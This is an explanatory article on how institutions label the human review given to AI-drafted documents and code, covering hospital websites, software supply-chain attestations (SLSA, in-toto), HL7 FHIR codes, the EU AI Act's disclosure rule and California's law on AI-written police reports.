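# Review-status labels for AI-drafted documents and code in high-stakes institutions

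## What is a review-status label, and why do AI drafts raise the question?

A review-status label is a formal marker, readable by people or machines, that records what checking a document or piece of code has received. Editors, auditors and programmers used such markers long before AI systems could write. Hospitals, courts, police forces, public agencies and software projects now receive many AI drafts, meaning texts, records or code that an AI system produced wholly or largely and that nobody has yet accepted as final. Their staff can check only some of these drafts closely. One proposal is to mark each draft with the review it has had, so that readers can judge how far to rely on it.

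EARS, a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) website that explains hearing loss, hearing devices and tinnitus to patients, is a small example of review-status labels in use. Its page *What “AI Draft” Means* defines three badges for the site's English pages. "AI Draft" means that AI helped write the page and staff then checked it for clarity, sourcing and safety framing (chiefly the advice on when to see a doctor), but no clinician has edited it. "Clinician-edited" means that one clinician has made a first pass. "Clinically reviewed" means that a review team has made a second pass, checking medical accuracy as well as safety framing.

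Each badge comes with advice on when to use the page. Patients can use an "AI Draft" page to learn what a term means, how a hearing test works or what to ask at an appointment. The site suggests the other two kinds of page for new or alarming symptoms, complicated cases, and major medical decisions such as surgery. Each badge is a tier, the term such schemes use for one step on a defined scale of review.

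The scheme is careful, but a reader could still misread several of its labels. A person has already gone over any page marked "AI Draft", though the label sounds like raw machine output. The definition of "Clinician-edited" lists clarity, safety framing and consistent directions to other parts of the site, but a reader could think a clinician has vouched for the facts. Medical accuracy appears only in the definition of the next tier. The longer rules in UCSF EARS's *Editorial Standards* blur this distinction because they put both clinician badges under one heading that includes agreement with current clinical guidelines. Translations have two labels of their own. "Clinically reviewed" describes the English source, so a patient may read a medically reviewed page in a translation that no professional translator has checked.

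AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards, uses a plainer marker. Its entry for a Californian statute on AI-written police reports, *California SB 524*, opens with a summary by a language model and this notice: "This machine-generated summary is awaiting review by an AGORA editor. Use with caution." Unlike most AI drafts, the summary comes with the source needed to check it. The text of the statute is further down the same page, and a reader can compare the two in a few minutes.

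The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the archive describes the yes-or-no fields behind the notice. A language model drafts each summary, which is flagged as "unreviewed machine output" until an annotator has reviewed and revised it. A second annotator, the "validator", then reads the whole document and settles any disagreements with the first, and a separate field records this step. Anyone who downloads the data can filter out whatever has not reached the stage they want. The observatory flags the machine summaries even though it has found them generally reliable. It intends them mainly for skimming, which limits the harm from a missed error.

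### Origin, review, sign-off and approval

Both schemes deal with several facts about a draft that people often conflate when they talk about "AI content". Its origin is who or what produced it. Its review is who checked it, and for what. Sign-off is a named person's statement that they accept responsibility for it. Approval is a decision that people may use it for some purpose. A draft can have any of these without the others, and much of the confusion about labels comes from treating one as evidence of another.

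The EARS site's policy is to approve "AI Draft" pages for general reading before clinicians review them. Its editors publish such a page once it meets their editorial standards and seems useful, and the clinical faculty look at it later. That may be sensible for an article on how to talk to relatives about hearing loss. But the page's presence on a university medical site is not evidence that a doctor has read it, and the badge is there to keep readers from assuming one has.

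The badge names mix origin with review status. *Editorial Standards* describes the badges as review-status labels, but "AI Draft" also works as an origin label, meaning one that records AI involvement rather than checking. When the page moves up to "Clinically reviewed", the badge no longer mentions AI. This matters little to a patient who cares only about accuracy, but a researcher who wants to know how often AI-drafted health pages contain errors would need the origin recorded separately.

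None of the EARS definitions requires a named clinician, so the badges show review but not sign-off. When UC San Diego Health doctors use AI to help answer patients' messages, each reply states that part of it "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* This notice gives the text's origin, its review status and the reviewer's name. It still falls slightly short of sign-off, because editing a message is not quite the same as accepting responsibility for it, though most patients would probably read it that way. The health system's AI governance committee had debated whether to include the notice, since clinicians already use other writing shortcuts and some members thought mentioning AI might worry patients. The committee chose disclosure partly because an AI-assisted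 reply may not sound like the patient's usual doctor.

The California statute keeps the elements separate. It requires a printed statement of AI use and an officer's signature to confirm review and accuracy, and it specifies that an earlier AI draft is not the officer's statement.

Review is supposed to catch errors like this one from a hospital. In slides published by the National Academies, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, described a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Doctor and patient agreed to stop the drug, but the AI scribe, a tool that listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note, wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

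Those two words would not look odd to a pharmacist or to the next doctor who opens the record. Both are downstream readers, meaning people or computer systems that use an item after it has left the place where it was drafted. They were not in the room and often cannot easily ask someone who was. An origin label on the note would give them a general reason to be wary without identifying the drug as the thing to check.

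Yazdany could catch the error because she had taken part in the decision. Her reading counts as review, but not as independent review, which is checking by someone who neither wrote the item nor instructed the AI that wrote it. AGORA's validator is an independent reviewer in this sense. Independence usually strengthens a check, since a fresh reader does not share the first person's assumptions. Here it would probably have weakened the check, because a colleague with only the note, and no recording of the visit, would have had little reason to query the line. A scale that always places "independently reviewed" above "reviewed by the treating doctor" would therefore rank some clinical notes in the wrong order.

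An item can also keep its review label when the review has failed. Rubber-stamping is approving an item without checking its substance, as when a doctor at the end of a long clinic signs twenty notes unopened. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors because a machine produced it, and it can affect even someone who reads every line. More time or fewer notes might help the hurried doctor, but a reader who trusts the tool too much could still overlook "Continue tacrolimus" with plenty of time. In either case, the record appears to have been properly reviewed by a human but still contains the mistake.

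### Cheap drafts and expensive checking

None of this would matter much if experts could read everything. In many places they once roughly could, because people wrote the notes and code, and the time that took limited how much anyone had to check. AI has largely removed that limit. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its AI model Claude internally, says that doing the work "now costs almost nothing in human time", although it still uses computing power. It adds that human review becomes the bottleneck if Anthropic's engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

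Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase rose from the low single digits, in percentage terms, before February 2025 to above 80 percent by May 2026. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions, according to the company's amended share prospectus, as Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The prospectus also puts the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic builds Claude, and few hospitals or courts will use AI this heavily soon. Volume of code is also a poor measure of useful work, as the company has warned, but it is the relevant measure for reviewers, because somebody has to decide whether to read each line.

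Hospitals have also adopted AI drafting quickly, though on a less extreme scale. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use the Epic records system had adopted AI note-drafting tools by June 2025, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Not every doctor in those hospitals necessarily uses the tools, but use can spread quickly. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) followed an academic health system that offered an AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on one day in January 2025. Eleven weeks later, a fifth of visit notes included its text.

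Checking has not sped up as much as drafting. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reported on a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions that linked AI scribes to only modest savings in documentation time. The savings may be modest because clinicians type less but still have to read and correct what the scribe wrote, although other explanations also fit.

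The evidence from software is more direct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Of these developers, 77.8 percent said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. These are impressions rather than counts, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found in one software firm's records that the load per reviewer had doubled.

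AI already does some of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge, and the company estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a real gain, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but by that estimate the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI for review, or saw AI comments on the changes they reviewed, had less trouble with the volume of review. Its results do not support the idea that AI review removes the problem. The study cannot establish cause and effect, however, and its interviews suggest that teams already swamped with reviews may be the ones that turn to AI reviewers.

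A team that can closely read fifty drafts a day can read only one in eight if four hundred arrive. It can cap the number of drafts, skim them all, or read some closely and let the others go forward unread. Review-status labels are for the third option. They might help the team direct its reading time to the drafts that need it and warn downstream readers about the rest, though they don't increase how much the team can read.

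The usefulness of such a warning depends on what the reader can do with it. Someone who sees "AI Draft" on the EARS site can look for a better-reviewed page or call a doctor, but a defendant cannot choose a police report that had more checking. Clinical records guide the next prescription, and court orders bind the parties whether or not the judge read every line of the draft. Officials take facts from government reports and repeat them in further reports. Many of the users of software are other programs, which will run unreviewed code as readily as any other unless someone has set them up to look for a label and act on it.

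People who want to keep human oversight of AI drafts in these settings disagree about whether and how to label them. Some would grade every draft by the review it has had, so that lightly checked material can serve low-stakes purposes while experts concentrate on the rest. Others would mark only that AI produced the draft, which is easier to record than how well someone checked it. A third group would drop labels and hold a named person fully responsible for whatever the institution issues, no matter who or what drafted it.

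## What should a review label record?

Suppose a hospital has two AI-drafted documents about the same blood thinner. A pharmacist has compared every figure in the first, a dosing table, with the manufacturer's prescribing information. A physician has read the second, a patient leaflet, to make sure it is kind and easy to follow, but has not checked the doses it mentions. Both documents could truthfully be labelled "expert reviewed", and a nurse who relied on that label could use a dose from the leaflet that nobody had checked.

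The problem is the label, which leaves out what the review was for. A reader who took no part in a review needs about seven facts to judge it, and these two documents differ on most of them.

| Field | Dosing table | Patient leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The file as it stood after the check | The file as it stood after the reading |
| Origin | AI draft | AI draft |
| Reviewer and competence | Pharmacist who specialises in blood thinners | General physician |
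| Independence | Had no part in the drafting | Wrote the instructions for the AI |
| Scope and standard | Every dose, against the prescribing information | Tone and clarity, against no source |
| Date | 3 March | 3 March |
| Accountable person | Head of pharmacy | Nobody |

The date of review matters even if nobody edits the file, because the manufacturer may revise its advice and make a correct table wrong. The accountable person can be someone other than the reviewer, as when a pharmacist vouches for the figures and the head of pharmacy approves them for use on the wards. The label should also state whether the reviewer was independent, but cases like the tacrolimus note are a reason not to rank reviews by independence.

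Labels in use tend to record less than this. A patient reading the UC San Diego notice that Becker's Hospital Review quoted cannot tell whether the named physician checked the drug names against the chart or only softened the wording.

Software can fill in most of the seven fields, which helps staff who already lack time to read the drafts. It can record the version, the date, the origin, and the reviewer's name and job. It can often determine independence too, by checking whether the same account prompted the AI. A person still has to enter the scope of the check, which is the field that best separates the dosing table from the leaflet. Gary Dickinson addressed a similar concern about workload in a comment to HL7, a body that sets standards for exchanging health records. He wrote that details of who did what are often lost for good unless a system captures them at the time, and that they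 should come from what the system already "knows", without extra typing by the clinician.

### One ladder or several

A single scale of levels is much easier to read than seven fields, but software security tried one and gave it up. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for showing how a piece of software was produced. The early version in SLSA's *Requirements* had four levels, which combined the handling of source code with the "build", the process that turns source code into a program people can run. Two-person review was required only at level 4. A project could have two people review every change and still get no higher than level 2 because its builds did not run in isolation, and a project with no review at all could reach the same level.

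SLSA version 1.0 split the levels into tracks that each measure one aspect of security, so a project can get credit for progress on one track without waiting for another. It also removed source code from the framework. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added source code back as its own track (SLSA, 2025).

A hospital could likewise grade accuracy and readability separately. The dosing table would get a high grade for accuracy and none for readability, and the leaflet would get the reverse. But few nurses will study several scales at a bedside, so the visible label probably has to be a short phrase that names the check, such as "doses checked by a pharmacist", with a link to the full record.

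### Tying a label to a version

Even a complete label misleads if someone changes the document afterwards. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file. An unchanged file always gives the same hash, but editing a single character changes it. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash.

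When the pharmacist finishes reviewing the dosing table, her software calculates its hash and puts it in a short, machine-readable statement with the result of the review. She signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that only she holds. The signed statement is called an attestation. Months later, a nurse's software can recalculate the hash from the copy on the ward and compare it with the one in the attestation. It can then use the pharmacist's public key, which anyone may have, to confirm that the signature is hers. If somebody has changed 5 mg to 50 mg, the hashes will differ and the label will not apply to the altered file.

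Programmers already have a standard format for attestations from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps in making a piece of software. Its *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a "subject", which contains the item's hash, and a "predicate", which contains the claim about the item. Software matches the claim to the item by the hash alone, so the claim still applies to the reviewed table if someone renames it, and doesn't apply to an unreviewed file given the same name. Under SLSA's *Software attestations*, the signature in the outer envelope identifies whoever made the statement.

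A guest post by in-toto's maintainers (SLSA, 2023) gives a sample attestation of human code review. It contains the hash of one exact version of the code, the result "PASSED", a link to the review and the time. A signature adds the identity of whoever made the claim. The attestation has no field for the reviewer's competence or independence, or for what they looked at, so "PASSED" is about as informative as "expert reviewed". The linked review may contain the missing detail, if the reader has access to it and time to read it.

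Anyone can propose a new in-toto predicate type, so a hospital could design one with a field for scope. A hospital can also handle competence outside the label, through an in-toto layout, which is a signed list of the steps an item must go through and the people who may carry out each one. The layout could accept only pharmacists' keys for the dose check. The leaflet would then fail verification for dosing use without a pharmacist's signature, no matter how many physicians had signed it.

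Any edit voids a label tied to a document's hash, whether it corrects a comma or changes a dose. The current rules in SLSA's *Source* make re-review manageable by requiring the system to show reviewers each change in readable form, so a second reviewer can check the comma without rereading the rest. The rules also require somebody to review any further changes the author makes while the review is under way.

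A change of setting is harder to catch than an edit. Suppose someone copies the adult dosing table, unaltered, into a handbook for the children's ward. The hash still matches and the signature is still valid, but the pharmacist never checked those doses for children. Under SLSA's rules, approval of code holds only for a particular context, such as one line of development in one project, and reviewed code that moves elsewhere generally needs another review. A document's label needs the same limit, and the simplest way to set it is to note the intended use in the scope field.

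### What SLSA's source levels reveal about review

SLSA's source track has four levels, and the first three can be met without anyone reading the code:

- Level 1 requires a version control system, which keeps each version of the code distinct.
- Level 2 adds a permanent history, with attestations of who changed what and when.
- At level 3, the system also enforces the organisation's own technical rules, such as a rule that the code must pass its tests.
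- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on protected branches, the lines of development that the organisation has chosen to guard.

A project full of unread AI code could thus be at level 3 of 4, which sounds like a good mark. Even level 4 is limited evidence of review. It covers only changes made since the project adopted it, so the product may still contain older code that nobody checked. Under the rules, reviewers should at least look at security, but they need not confirm that the code does its job well. These choices are reasonable for a framework concerned mainly with tampering, but would be poor for a scheme meant to show how carefully people had read a draft.

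The level 4 rule also has an odd result for AI drafts, because the number of people who must review one depends on whose account submits it. A "trusted person" must be a human, so an AI reviewer's approval does not count. If an AI agent submits code through its own account, two people have to approve it. If a developer uploads the same code under their own name, the developer counts as one of the two, even though they may not have read it, and only one colleague has to review it. Two-party review made sense when the person who uploaded code had normally written it and so knew what was in it, but with an AI draft, the colleague may be the only person who has read the code.

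SLSA makes an exception for "trusted robots", automated tools that an organisation may allow to merge changes without two-party review. Its examples are simple tools, such as bots that move code from one project to another. The definition requires that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows one developer's prompts does not fit the spirit of that rule, though an organisation could argue that a prompt is not part of the agent's code.

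SLSA is most useful as a model for handling missing labels. A version of the code with no attestation of its level counts as level 0. If someone strips the label, the code looks less trustworthy than it is, which wastes some effort but is fairly safe. Losing an origin label is more dangerous, because an AI draft without one looks like human work.

### Documents made of several parts

Many documents combine material that has had different amounts of checking. A cautious rule is that the whole inherits the lowest tier among the parts it relies on:

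tier of the whole = minimum of the tiers of the parts it relies on

If experts have reviewed nineteen of a report's twenty passages, an average would make it 95 percent reviewed, but the lowest-tier rule makes it unreviewed. The rule makes sense if the twentieth passage contains the maximum dose on which the report's main recommendation depends, because an error there could harm a patient even if the other nineteen passages are correct. If the twentieth passage is a list of acknowledgements, the recommendation does not rely on it and can keep the higher tier.

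Computer security has had a rule of this kind since the 1970s, when Kenneth Biba described a "low-water-mark" policy for protecting data from corruption. A program that reads a less trustworthy file drops to that file's level and can no longer alter files above that level. But a program's level can only fall, so one that runs long enough and reads widely enough ends up at the lowest level, unable to do much of its work.

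If each passage in a twenty-passage report has a 95 percent chance of having been reviewed, and the chances are independent, the report has only about a 36 percent chance of having been reviewed throughout. If a briefing relies on five such reports, the chance that all five were fully reviewed is about 0.6 percent. In practice, unreviewed passages probably cluster in certain documents, which would raise these figures. Still, an institution that labelled only whole documents would soon be marking most of its long ones "unreviewed", and its staff would learn to ignore the label.

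Labelling each passage separately largely answers this objection. Readers of the report can use the nineteen reviewed passages and treat the twentieth with caution. The executive summary inherits the low tier only where it draws on that passage. Repair also takes little work, because an expert can raise the tier of the whole report by reviewing the one weak passage. Programs in Biba's model have no comparable way to regain a higher level. With a single label on the whole document, the expert wouldn't know which passage was weak and would have to reread all twenty.

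SLSA allows something similar for code. Its summary attestation has an optional field for the levels of a project's components, separate from the project's own level. Readers can then apply the lowest-tier rule themselves if they think a weak component matters.

The lowest review tier among a document's passages is only an upper limit on the document's own tier, because every passage can be reviewed without anyone reading the whole document. A patient's report might include an instruction to stop a drug in one passage and list the drug in next month's plan in another, even though the second passage was correct when its reviewer saw it. Only someone who reads the whole report can catch the contradiction or notice that an important warning is missing. A document with labeled passages therefore also needs a separate record of whether anyone has read it from beginning to end.

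### How HL7 dropped its clinician-review code

HL7 has recently had to decide which of these facts to require in health records. Its FHIR standard divides a record into "resources", such as a lab result or a care plan, which computer systems can exchange. In September, *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025) by John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security working group, described a project to mark AI's influence on this data. A short tag on a resource would show that AI had been involved, and a separate "Provenance" record could give details such as the model, its version and the prompt. In December, *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) presented the resulting guide as a way to help people judge whether AI-derived data are reliable or "need further review".

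The main tag was an existing HL7 code, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which labels only the content's origin. In the January 2026 ballot version of *AI Transparency on FHIR*, HL7 acknowledged that AIAST does not indicate whether a clinician reviewed the output, and added some experimental codes. One of these, CLINAST_AIRPT, meant that a clinician had reviewed and asserted content that an AI system originally reported. With that code, any system reading the record could have told a reviewed AI draft from an unreviewed one by checking a single field.

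The experimental codes no longer appear in version 1.0.0, which HL7's *Validation Results for AITransparency* (2026) listed in November as a trial-use release. HL7's change log records the removal under ticket titles such as "Remove experimental provenance codes" and "Remove code AIRPT", but gives no reasons. The ballot text described the codes as a trial and said that useful ones would eventually move to HL7's general terminology, so perhaps these did not prove useful enough.

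Another plausible reason is that the code partly duplicated a fuller record, since examples in HL7's ballot version already recorded a human verifier in Provenance. Another is that the code had the same weakness as "expert reviewed", because clinicians would have used it whether they had checked one number or everything.

The case for making AIAST mandatory is better documented. In July 2026, an HL7 draft still recommended the tag without requiring it, on the grounds that tags "may have adverse effects" in some uses. By August, Moehrke leaned towards requiring it. In Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), he argued that without the label, "you're always probing for Provenance", meaning software must run an extra search for every resource. He reported that replies in the project's online discussion were almost all in favour. He also stressed that the guide takes no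 position on where AI is appropriate. That neutrality may have helped, since it is easier to agree that AI was involved in a record than on what counts as a proper review.

Version 1.0.0 requires the origin label on every AI-influenced resource, but Provenance, the only place to record human review, is optional. HL7 warns that a missing Provenance record does not mean AI was uninvolved. Likewise, a record with no human verifier means either that nobody checked the content or that nobody recorded the check.

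HL7's use cases list "Was the AI output reviewed by a human?" among a clinician's key questions, but the mandatory label does not record the answer. In another use case, a system that recommends medicines may need to exclude AI-influenced data. If it filters by AIAST alone, it will discard AI-drafted allergy entries whether a doctor has confirmed them with the patient or nobody has read them, and losing a confirmed allergy could itself be dangerous.

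HL7 handles mixed content better. Version 1.0.0 applies a form of the lowest-tier rule to origin, so a resource must carry AIAST even if AI produced only one element of it. Further labels can then mark which elements AI produced. In one example, AI wrote the conclusion of a diagnostic report and did not influence the rest, so a cautious system can drop the conclusion and keep the other findings. Provenance can also point to single elements, so a hospital could record that a doctor verified the diagnosis but not the follow-up plan.

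Requiring that fuller record need not add much work. In the walkthrough, the developer Malte Sussdorff described software in use at two German practices with about ten doctors. It transcribes speech, removes identifying details, and has a language model suggest entries for the record. A doctor approves the suggestions before the software saves them with Provenance attached. Sussdorff put the work of adding the guide's features at about an hour of set-up with an AI agent and a day of implementation. In the display he is building, an "AI assisted" marker will appear beside each affected field, and clicking it will open the full record. This is close to the short label with linked details that the dosing table needed, but the visible part still gives only the origin. A hospital that wanted to keep the review status when records move to another system could make Provenance compulsory in its own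 rules, which the guide allows, and show the reviewer's role beside the AI marker.

### Scales that grade AI involvement

Some schemes have several tiers, but the tiers grade how much of the work AI did rather than how it was reviewed. Moehrke's original plan distinguished data that AI authored, data that AI recommended and a human approved, and data that a human wrote with AI's help. Only the second category includes a check. An entry that AI wrote in full and a doctor later approved could arguably go in either of the first two. The third doesn't show whether anyone else looked at the result.

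A four-level framework for university teaching, published in *EDUCAUSE Review* in March 2026, ranks work by how much AI contributed. Washington and Lee University's *A Framework for AI Transparency* summarises the levels as running from "minimal" use, such as brainstorming, to "comprehensive" use, where AI generates most of the material. Lecturers disclose more and keep fuller records as AI's share grows. This suits a university, where honesty about authorship matters for its own sake, but AI's share is a poor guide to reliability. A quiz that AI wrote and two lecturers checked would rank as heavier AI use than one that a tired lecturer wrote alone, though the first is probably more reliable.

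Under the framework, lecturers at the "significant" level of AI use keep an edit history, which would at least show whether they had changed the AI's text. But Washington and Lee also supplies disclosure statements to copy and paste, and the one for "moderate" use states that the material was "reviewed, revised, and fact-checked by me to ensure absolute accuracy". This claim is part of the standard wording for that level of AI use, so a lecturer can paste it in without having reviewed anything.

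## What do current laws require of AI-drafted text?

The European Union and California have both passed laws that require a notice on some AI drafts. The EU law lets a publisher omit the notice after reviewing the text and taking responsibility for it, but a California police report drafted with AI must carry the notice even after an officer reviews and signs it. Both notices label the text's origin, and neither law sets up tiers of review.

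### The EU: review removes the label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever used the AI, normally an organisation rather than an individual employee, must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text. Disclosure is not required if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

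Many drafts that hospitals and agencies handle fall outside Article 50(4). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat text as published only if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated readers can access it. Clinical notes and internal memos therefore need no label under the article. A hospital's public web page about blood thinners almost certainly does, because the Commission counts public health as a matter of public interest.

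Police may omit the label, even if no human has reviewed the text, where a law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Commission's example is an AI-written warning of a terrorist threat on social media. Many readers of such a warning would probably want to know if nobody had checked it.

The Commission sets a fairly demanding standard for review. Someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval without real engagement do not count. The physician who read the blood-thinner leaflet only for its tone would not meet this standard. The standard looks lower in one of the Commission's examples, though, where an AI-generated safety warning qualifies because a public official "approved" it.

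If an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exemption lapses. A web editor who asks a chatbot to shorten the reviewed leaflet must label it or have someone review it again. Tying the label to a hash of the text would be stricter, because any edit would void the label. The Commission's rule on later changes mentions only AI, so it does not cover a colleague who mistypes a dose by hand after the review. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

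The publisher must make the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts a website's terms and conditions as a place to put them, but it rejects terms of use that people often do not read as a place for the AI notice itself. A publisher can thus replace a prominent label with a name that few readers will see.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), published in final form on 10 June, sets out what organisations that sign it must do to use the exemption. Media companies that are already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need an internal policy with two main elements:

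- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the staff and procedures they use to review text before publication

Publishers do not have to document individual reviews. An inspector who doubts that anyone checked a particular page could find a sound policy and a responsible editor but no record of the review. Some publishers will probably keep records anyway, since fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

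On 8 July 2026, the European Commission found the Code adequate as a way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did the same the next day, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, although following it does not conclusively prove that they have obeyed the law. Non-signatories must demonstrate compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information, so they may have more reason than signatories to keep a record of each review.

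The Code describes the label as information about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness. But because text that had a qualifying review is exempt, a reader who knows the rule can infer that a labelled article probably had no such review, unless the publisher chose to label it anyway. An unlabelled article is harder to interpret, because it may be human writing, a reviewed AI draft, a police text covered by the exception, or an AI draft whose publisher broke the rule.

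Reviewed text may still carry a machine-readable mark showing that AI generated it. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to build such a mark into much of their output, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This duty applies even if a publisher reviews the text. But rewriting the text can destroy the mark, and the mark would not show whether anyone had checked the text.

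### California: the label stays

California's SB 524, effective January 2026, added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. It requires each police agency to have a policy under which AI-assisted official reports name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that it is accurate. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

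Summaries of the law differ on these details. LCW's *SB 524* (2025), a law firm's update for public employers, states that agencies must put the notice on every page, keep all drafts and log who made edits. The enacted text, in AGORA's copy, allows the notice to go on each page "or within the body of the text", only requires agencies to keep the first draft, and does not require the audit trail to include edits.

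The bill's history probably explains the confusion. It originally required agencies to keep all drafts "in a manner that allows ready access", according to the versions hosted by the news organisation CalMatters. Legislators limited this to the first draft and dropped the phrase about access. They later moved the duty to maintain the audit trail from the AI program to the agency.

The floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025) reports comments from two groups about requirements that were not in the version it covers. That version, dated 3 September, required only the first draft to be kept. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police group, objected to a duty to keep every draft. The California Public Defenders Association, which supported the bill, listed an edit log among the bill's requirements, though that version no longer had one.

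The narrower rule covers only the first draft, which the law defines as the initial document or narrative that AI alone produced. If an officer dislikes that draft and generates another, the agency need not keep the second. Anyone who later compares the first draft with the signed report could credit the officer with sentences that AI wrote on its second attempt. Requiring agencies to keep every AI draft would have prevented this, but it would have added the storage and paperwork that the police group complained about.

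The law also covers fewer tools than its notice suggests. Its definition refers to systems that draft report narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. That seems to exclude spell-checkers, which the police group feared the law would cover. Arguably, it also excludes an ordinary chatbot when an officer types notes into it and pastes the result into a report.

### Draft One and compliance so far

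The duty to keep drafts was a problem for Draft One, a tool from the police supplier Axon that writes report narratives from body-camera audio. Police in Fresno were using it when the governor signed the bill, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported the bill, called Draft One the most popular product of its kind and found that it was designed not to keep a log of who wrote what. In July 2025, EFF had publicised a recorded discussion in which an Axon product manager said the company chose not to store original drafts to spare its customers "disclosure headaches".

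EFF concluded that Axon would have to change Draft One, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using it. The public defenders had told legislators that Draft One could already do everything the bill required if agencies changed its settings. An older edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* shows they were right about the audit trail, since it explains how to generate one for a user or a report, but according to EFF's evidence they were wrong about saving drafts.

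Axon appears to have changed the product since then. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) has a section called "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests that agencies can now keep first drafts, or at least track whether they have kept them. The section is not evidence that agencies do either.

There is little public evidence of compliance, partly because Section 13663 does not require agencies to report to the state and has no penalty of its own. Police departments in California must generally post their policies online, so an outsider can check whether a policy exists. To find out whether officers add the notice and agencies keep the drafts, someone would have to examine the reports themselves, usually through a records request or a court case.

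Some agencies have little to comply with because they do not use AI to write reports. The California Highway Patrol told legislators in 2025 that it did not. San Diego's police banned AI-written reports earlier this year but are now looking for a tool to help write them (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The department's request for information, issued on 31 July, estimates a contract at between $500,000 and $3 million and requires that officers keep control of the content and structure of their reports. The request does not commit the department to buy anything, but it suggests that the new duties have not deterred the department.

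Utah passed a similar law in 2025. According to EFF, it requires AI-assisted police reports to include a disclaimer and officers to certify that they checked the reports for accuracy. EFF considers California's law stronger.

### One text under both designs

Suppose an AI system drafts an account of a road collision from a recording. A witness on the recording says the traffic light was amber, but the system writes that it was red. A European city wants to publish the account on its website, and a California police officer wants to file it as a report. In each place, a knowledgeable person checks the draft against the recording, corrects the colour and takes responsibility for the text. A year later, a reader could learn the following.

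| Question | European city's page | California police report |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI help write it? | Not shown | Yes, with the name of the program |
| Who is responsible? | A person or office named somewhere on the site | The officer who signed |
| Did anyone check it? | Not shown for this page | The officer signed that they did |
| What did the AI write? | City need not keep the draft | "Red", in the retained first draft |
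| What was the source? | City need not record it | Audit trail identifies the recording |

The law requires the agency to keep the draft and audit trail for a police report, but it does not give a defendant or journalist a new right to see them. It also does not require the agency to keep the recording for as long as the report, though other rules may.

If both reviewers missed the error, the European page has "red" with no label, and its readers have no particular reason to doubt it. In California, the notice gives a defence lawyer a reason to ask questions, but only the recording would reveal this mistake, because the first draft also contains "red". Keeping the first draft is more useful for finding out what an officer changed than what the officer missed. An unchanged draft might make the lawyer suspect that nobody read it closely, but it could equally mean that the AI got everything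 else right.

Neither design records which facts the reviewer checked or what they were checked against. The signature California requires covers every fact in the report, so a lawyer cannot tell from it whether the officer replayed the recording or relied on memory.

### Stigma, clutter and the lasting record

The police group's main objection to California's notice was that courts and the public could take it to mean that a report is less reliable, even if the officer had used AI very little and corrected the draft. Defence lawyers could exploit that impression. The EU's exemption avoids this problem for properly reviewed text. It also keeps notices from appearing on nearly everything, which would make them useless for deciding what to doubt.

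The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check their text. A newspaper that thinks an AI label will put readers off can avoid it by having an editor verify the article. A less careful publisher might claim a review that barely took place to avoid the label, and this would be hard to disprove because the Code doesn't require a record for each article.

The case for California's design rests on how prosecutors use police reports. The public defenders told legislators that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on these reports when they file charges, without investigating for themselves. If so, an error that the officer misses could lead directly to a prosecution. The record would also let a police agency find the reports that named a faulty program, such as one that turned out to mishear a particular accent. A European publisher could do the same only if it had chosen to keep a list.

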